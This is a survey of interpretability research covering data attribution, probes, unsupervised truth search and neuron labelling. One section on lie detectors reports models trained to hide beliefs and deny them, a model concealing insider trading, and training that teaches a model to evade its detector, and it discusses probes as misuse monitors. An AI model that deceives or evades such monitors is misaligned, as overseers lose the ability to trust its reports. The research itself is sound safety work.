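A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on tasks with known answers. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and a few harmful ones. They then used several methods to try to identify the training examples that had caused a harmful response. The baseline, RepSim, looked for training examples that produced activations similar to those of the response.

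When half of the examples were harmful, the influence methods identified them on Llama 2 with 92.5 to 95 per cent accuracy, and RepSim with 97.5 per cent. When only 8 per cent were harmful, the influence methods' accuracy was between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent, and RepSim's was 97.7 per cent. One influence method attributed a response about insider trading to a set of tips on recycling paper. RepSim was also more accurate when the data contained several planted trigger phrases, and when the task was to identify examples from the same category as a test case. On arithmetic problems, the influence methods did nearly as well as RepSim.

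Li and colleagues blamed approximation errors and the uncertain convergence of fine-tuning. Most fundamentally, they blamed the definition of influence, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC, so their results do not directly contradict Anthropic's.

The harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 90 per cent of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with less than 1 per cent after training on ordinary instructions alone. But if 20 examples teach the model the same behaviour, deleting any one of them may change very little. An accurate estimate of the effect of single deletions could therefore give each of them a low score, which would not help an engineer find the harmful data.

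### Measuring accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the wider problem training data attribution, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to score its methods. To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and check how well the attribution scores predict each new model's outputs. Retrieval benchmarks measure whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, such as documents that state a fact the model has just repeated. The experiments with harmful instructions resemble retrieval, which suits a search for similar texts. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a document that states a fact may be one of thousands that do, and deleting it may not change the model's outputs.

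The biggest advance on the prediction measure came from Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which does not use the Hessian formula. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that MAGIC gives every training example an adjustable weight and computes the derivative of the final output with respect to these weights, through every step of the training run. This takes about as much compute as training. The result is one number per example, and the sum for any group of examples predicts the effect of deleting that group.

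In *MAGIC* (2025), this method had a linear datamodeling score close to 1.0 when the researchers deleted 1 per cent of the data, while older methods often scored below 0.4. The score fell when they deleted 20 per cent, because the true effect curves away from the straight-line prediction. The example of the mean shows the same error, since the 10 was a fifth of the data. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate which demonstrations would most improve a robot's performance.

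MAGIC needs the original data and the whole training procedure, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model, so work on less demanding approximations continues. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make a text it has generated more or less likely, and look for the training examples whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods, but call attribution a fundamental open problem. The PBRF has also become a standard way to interpret the Hessian-based estimates. Barez and colleagues present it as a response to the poor performance of the original formula, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to weight the examples used to build a steering direction.

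### Which question came back

Suppose a publisher wants to know how a chatbot would behave if its developer had never trained it on a certain book. Influence functions were originally meant to answer this without retraining, but the 2020 and 2022 tests showed that they usually could not for deep networks. A developer with the full training procedure can now get much closer to the answer with MAGIC. The revived influence function instead estimates how the finished model would change if someone pushed it slightly away from the book while holding the rest of its behaviour steady. That estimate may help a researcher guess which texts support a behaviour, but it does not answer the publisher's question.

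Probes and neuron labels also survived with narrower claims. For influence functions, researchers stated the narrower claim as an equation, so anyone with a small enough model can compute the exact answer and measure the estimate's error.

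## Whether information found inside a model is used by it

Researchers use probes to study a model's activations. Their use spread quickly after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, because researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict words had also learned grammar.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences with known tags through the model and records the activation vector h for each word at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed. Only the probe learns, by adjusting its own weights until it turns most of the vectors into the right tags. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, a linear probe computes

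p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a direction, w·h measures how far the activation h lies along it, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For a set of 45 tags, the probe learns one direction per tag. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences.

Researchers took high probe scores for grammar, word structure and meaning as evidence that many models encoded these properties. But an activation usually identifies the word it came from. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe can therefore memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the model doesn't encode the word's role in the sentence.

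Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tag 17. Since the tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

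In an invented example, probe A correctly predicts 97 per cent of real tags and 92 per cent of random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 percentage points. Probe B correctly predicts 95 per cent and 65 per cent, so its selectivity is 30 points. Probe A is more accurate on real tags, but probe B's accuracy is better evidence about the model because probe B is much worse at memorising.

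Hewitt and Liang's own figures come from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 neurons learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Switching off random neurons during training, the most popular way of restraining probes, often lowered selectivity further. The choice of measure also changed which layer of ELMo ranked higher. Probes on the first layer were more accurate than those on the second, by 97.2 to 96.6 per cent, but probes on the second were more selective, by 31.4 to 26.0.

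Other researchers doubted that random tags were the right comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that learned the random tags with 74 per cent accuracy. It ranked last on selectivity among the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests gave the opposite result. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. These objections weaken selectivity as a way to rank probes, much as Binder and colleagues' objections weakened the randomisation test for saliency maps. If a probe does equally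 well on real and random tags, there is still no reason to credit the model for the result.

Researchers have since adapted the control to other confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict when patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

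A control experiment can be misinterpreted. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted properties of things, such as what a dog is and does, from BERT's representations of words. When they replaced the true categories with random ones, the score on one dataset fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they concluded that the method was insensitive to meaning. But this control left all the other properties intact, and when they shuffled the properties as a whole, the score fell to 0.10. Their results do not support their claim that the shuffled scores were nearly as high as the originals. Their more useful finding is that the best possible score on this dataset was only 0.27, which shows how much the sparseness of the data limits any such score.

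### Removing the property

A probe can pass its control and still find information the model never uses. A layer might encode where each phrase starts as a by-product of earlier processing, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT used a property by removing it from the model's internal representations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

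The researchers trained a linear probe for the property and removed the direction it found from every activation. If the direction is the first axis, for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Because removing any direction might damage the model, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word 94 per cent of the time. This figure is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment.

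| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

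The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, against about 4 for deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's word prediction depends on it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Deleting them meant removing 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7 per cent after either kind of removal.

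Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from deleting the property. Six is a small number for such a test, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can find information that the model does not use in the layer probed. The researchers suspected that BERT had used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of deletion experiment and found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two cases out of three. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, such a result is no evidence that the model uses the property. The problem did not appear with two newer, more precise ways of deleting a property.

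Attention weights can also seem to show what a model uses, because they are the proportions, adding up to one, in which an attention head combines information from other tokens. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that these weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They trained models to produce alternative weights, which did poorly on a simple diagnostic, so the existence of alternatives had not shown that the learned weights were useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention to find out which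 words mattered when saliency methods exist for that purpose, though those methods had failed tests too. Attention maps also remain easy to over-interpret. When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the tokens' representations, the maps still looked linguistically structured.

### Searching for truth without labels

One ambitious use of probes was to test whether a language model's statements match what it has learned. An ordinary probe needs examples that a person has labelled true or false, which will be hard to supply once models have learned things that people do not know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

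The method turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the final word does not give the answer away. It then trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from hedging. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

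CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on labels. In the most suggestive experiment, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Burns and colleagues presented this as initial evidence that a method could recover what a model knows when its output is false.

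The weak point was their assumption that few other features in a model would behave like truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Each probability would be either 0 or 1 and the two would always add up to one, so the loss would be zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

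The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds. They used film reviews, where the task was to decide whether each was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS at judging the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

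Nobody would add those words to a real dataset, so the researchers tried a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice answered questions wrongly whenever the subject was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors. The probes did not necessarily find a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the film reviews, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" appeared twice.

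CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, without using the logic of truth. This suggests that CCS's results came mostly from the contrasting pairs, and that the method finds whatever feature stands out most once the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, starts from the same diagnosis.

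Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had meanwhile found that CCS could fail even without a planted distraction. They tested it on plain statements and their negations, using the 33-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA. The probes reached low losses but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. The lowest possible score is 50, because the method keeps the better of the two ways of assigning "true" and "false". At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", despite a step in the method meant to prevent this.

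Training probes on labelled data did not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements about animals, cities and other subjects, each labelled true or false. One probe scored 82.6 per cent on scientific facts, a subject missing from its training data, but 40.8 per cent on the negations of such facts, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6 per cent. A probe can do well on data without negations by learning to detect "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed" instead of truth.

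Burns had suggested that a model would have few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues thought this unlikely, because a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals. Levinstein and Herrmann added that information counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it, a requirement that recalls amnesic probing. Suppose a forecaster's uncle always gives wrong stock tips. The forecaster can predict accurately by reversing them, but the reversed tips are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys the stocks he recommends. A probe can likewise extract accurate answers that the model does not use.

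### Lie detectors under changed conditions

By 2025 researchers had returned to probes trained on labelled data, now applied to larger models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations unlike the training data, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses when the alarm threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception.

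Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute re-examined that figure in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). They found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the probe's alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. That is still far better than chance, but a safety team that relied on the original figure would miss more than six times as many deceptive responses as it expected.

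Their larger concern was what the tests counted as a lie. A model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to treat the claim as true, or just learned to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave for such tests, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Some earlier failures and successes of lie detectors may therefore be weak evidence of whether they can detect lying.

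The researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of them treats the user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it chooses feminine word endings and explains why in its reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender if the user asks directly. The activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 in balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) on models that were only prompted to lie. On the newly trained models they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

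Changing the kind of deception creates other problems:

- Role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie as a contradiction of the answer that a model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny the facts. This is the Alice problem with labels.
- Misleading truths. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. A probe that looks for false statements has no reason to flag them.
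- Evasion. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that training can teach a model to evade its detector, and recommends using the detector only alongside other checks.

Simple baselines also perform well. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for lies it had been trained to tell. The best technique the company found, which also used a prompted model, reached 0.88. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for factual errors, found that a model's confidence in its output did at least as well as a probe in every model with more than 410 million weights. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction failed to correct the errors in all seven models tested, so a direction that helps detect errors may not help fix them. The probe's advantage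 was that it could flag an error before the model had written anything.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal, with at least 95 per cent probability". They consider this well out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector could be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. This remains plausible, and it requires only evidence that the detector catches bad behaviour at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

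### Probes as monitors

Probes that flag dangerous requests rest on this more modest claim. They need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed to answer. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Their best probes performed about as well as language models fine-tuned for the task, with up to a million times less computation. Probes were also among the simple methods that outperformed sparse autoencoders.

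*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This can happen, for example, when a probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the probe raises an alarm if the average is positive, and an attack takes up 20 tokens that score 3 each, while every other token scores −1. The average is 1 in a 40-token prompt, so the probe raises the alarm, but −0.96 in a 2,000-token prompt, so it misses the attack.

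Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team changed how the probe combines its scores. One design keeps the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, and another averages over short sliding windows and keeps the highest result. Both stop harmless text from diluting the signal. The team then paired the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had also found probes promising and cheap for detecting misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and Kramár's team used one of their designs as a baseline.

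The probe can work even if its direction is not the model's concept of a cyber-attack and the model does not use it. It can exploit any regularity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as long as that regularity also holds in the traffic the system receives. The evidence for the probe is therefore its error rates on particular kinds of prompt, which can change when the prompts do. Kramár and colleagues report that conversations with several turns and known jailbreaks remain only partly solved, and that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Auditors of lie detectors have begun to test in the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each probe on kinds of lie that were absent from its training data.

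## Whether a neuron means what its strongest examples suggest

A probe starts with a property the researcher has chosen and looks for it in the activations, while neuron labelling starts with a neuron and looks for a property that describes it. The researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, ranks them by how strongly each activates the neuron, and names whatever the top ten or twenty have in common. If they all mention dates, the researcher labels the neuron "dates". The method is quick and needs no labelled data, but it bases the label on a very small share of the examples, since the top twenty of a million texts are only 0.002 per cent of the collection.

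People who see a neuron labeled "dates" tend to conclude that it responds to dates and little else, and that the network relies on it to handle dates. Researchers have tested both conclusions.

### Does the network need the neuron?

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* reported that one of the network's 4,096 units still tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used every unit. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews respectively.

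In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest (2019) found that removing the "sentiment neuron" barely reduced a classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units outperformed the one that used the sentiment neuron. Evidently, many units carried information about sentiment, and the sentiment neuron was only a convenient place to read it. The writing experiment still stands, since holding the unit at a fixed value changed the text.

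Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) asked a similar question about image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They scored how strongly each unit favours one category:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then deleted units and measured how much accuracy fell. Highly selective units, which researchers had found easiest to label, were no more important than the rest.

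Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy. But deleting one unit could badly damage accuracy on a few categories, and selectivity predicted that damage well. Such damage has little effect on the overall figure because, in a classifier with 1,000 equally common categories, losing 40 points on one of them lowers the total by 0.04 points. The two teams agreed on the measurements, and Zhou's results showed that a "cat" label can be informative about how the network handles cats even if deleting the unit barely changes overall accuracy.

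The question arose again when researchers looked for neurons that store facts in language models. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues searched BERT for the neurons that contributed most to completing a factual sentence. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31 per cent. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Jingcheng Niu and colleagues objected that the same methods also find and edit neurons for grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. They concluded that the neurons store patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

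### One neuron, several datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google, is the best-known test of whether a neuron responds to what its label describes. They collected the sentences that most activated a given BERT neuron in several datasets, including questions, encyclopedia articles and books. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but those from another shared a different one. A researcher who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

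"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021) traced the false impression that a neuron encodes one simple concept mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one theme lie close together, and each dataset fills its own region of the space. A neuron is a direction in that space. The sentences furthest along any direction in a dataset are likely to come from one small corner of its region, and so to share a theme. In the same way, the northernmost towns of one country may all be fishing ports and those of another all mining towns, though north has nothing to do with fishing or mining. Directions that combined many neurons produced the same illusion, and people's readiness to see patterns in a short list of examples added to it.

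Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing each neuron's label on several datasets, since a concept that holds across all of them is much less likely to be an artifact of one dataset. They did not conclude that neurons have no meaning.

### Labels that a language model writes

Reading examples by hand does not scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, together with the activation on each token, and wrote a short label. It then used only the label to guess the activation on each token of new passages. The label's score was the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. This improved on reading examples by eye because it tested how well a label predicted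 the neuron's activations.

Most labels scored poorly. The average was about 0.15, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Labels written by human contractors also scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7 per cent) had labels that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variation. Cammarata later described these neurons as interpretable by the project's most generous measure, which was generous because the test passages included some that strongly activated the neuron. On randomly chosen passages alone, only 0.2 per cent of neurons passed.

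Jing Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit it. In a hypothetical case, a neuron labelled "years" activates on 50 sentences, of which 30 mention a year, and does not activate on another 70 that do. Its 20 strongest examples could all mention years, but the label is wrong about 20 of the 50 activations, and the neuron misses 70 of the 100 sentences that mention a year. Huang and colleagues also changed neurons' activations to see whether the model then behaved as if the concept had changed. Even the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

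One response was to allow a neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and writes a separate explanation for each. Many researchers instead stopped labelling neurons and turned to learned dictionaries of features.

### The cat and car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 famous for responding to both cats and cars. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he reversed his position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. When he looked again at the images that activate 4e:55, he saw that they share a V shape.

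Other images fit this reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. These cases test Cammarata's label better than the cats and cars do, because they could have contradicted it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is their common feature.

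The V-shape explanation calls for caution because people can find a common thread in almost any set of pictures after seeing them, as BERT's annotators did with sentences. The 2020 account also listed cat legs, so the V shape has to explain those too. A convincing test would score new images for how V-shaped they are and check how well the scores predict the neuron's activation.

Cammarata's wider explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its examples unrelated. Cammarata offers this explanation in place of superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons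 that served as evidence for superposition in 2020.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the retrained one. This suggests that design flaws caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that layer. However, we can't tell from this result what any particular neuron in the original was doing, because the retrained network is a different one.

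### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90 per cent

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, produced the figure that drew the most attention. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Hindustan Times also reports his audit of GPT-2 XL, in which he judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning.

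| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written label predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |

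The two GPT-2 XL figures differ because the test and the tools changed between 2023 and 2026, while the model stayed the same. The 2023 test required a label to predict a neuron's activation on each token, whereas the 2026 auditors had to decide whether the activations form one main group. A neuron for the Titanic can pass the newer test and fail the older one if, for instance, its label doesn't indicate how strongly the neuron responds to each word in a passage about the ship.

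Poles add another difference. A neuron in GPT-2 XL hardly ever goes far below zero, so its strong activations are all positive. In Qwen3-32B and most other recent models, a neuron multiplies two sums:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. The positive and negative extremes are the neuron's two poles, which can respond to different things. With 90 per cent of poles passing, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each end if the poles were independent, though the two jobs might differ.

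Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He considers these related, but a stricter auditor might count them as further meanings. He warns against treating the percentage as precise and says he included it partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. For strong activations in the smaller sets he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

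### What other researchers made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an anonymous OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that people would remember it as a major moment in science. Evžen Wybitul noted that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while many specialists, including Leo Gao, thought the work was merely fine. Mowshowitz called it good work that some had oversold, and noted that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent were not comparable. Ball was more guarded in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, than in his first reaction. He wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about his finding but wrong about what it means.

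One critic, Potts, who had worked on the 2023 test of GPT-4's labels, said the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. That estimate can be true even if most neurons have good labels, because the labels don't explain how millions of neurons combine.

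Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay was too loose in what it counted as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a serious problem for the 90 per cent figure, because accepting broader concepts raises the percentage. "Pointed things" covers cats, cars and pool tables, but it also covers many other inputs, and a label that broad is useful only if the neuron responds to most of them.

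According to Hindustan Times, he also worried that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it activates together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's label would include that role.

### Measurements behind the essay

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons' activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

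If a model depends mainly on strong activations, a label that describes only those covers most of what matters. The 2021 study of BERT had no evidence of such dependence. But a small average loss can hide severe damage to rare cases, just as overall accuracy hid damage to single categories in Zhou's image classifiers.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones use it, then grouped the results into roles, or modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The team does not claim that every neuron means one thing, and describes some as genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a separate model put to several uses:

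- It predicted whether a neuron would activate in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy. The alternative was random text, which is an easy contrast.
- It simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the model undid 73 per cent of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that the procedure could restore.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

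These tests come much closer to the 2023 standard than the 90 per cent audit does, because a wrong description would fail them. But the 73 per cent figure applies to the range of activations where descriptions work best.

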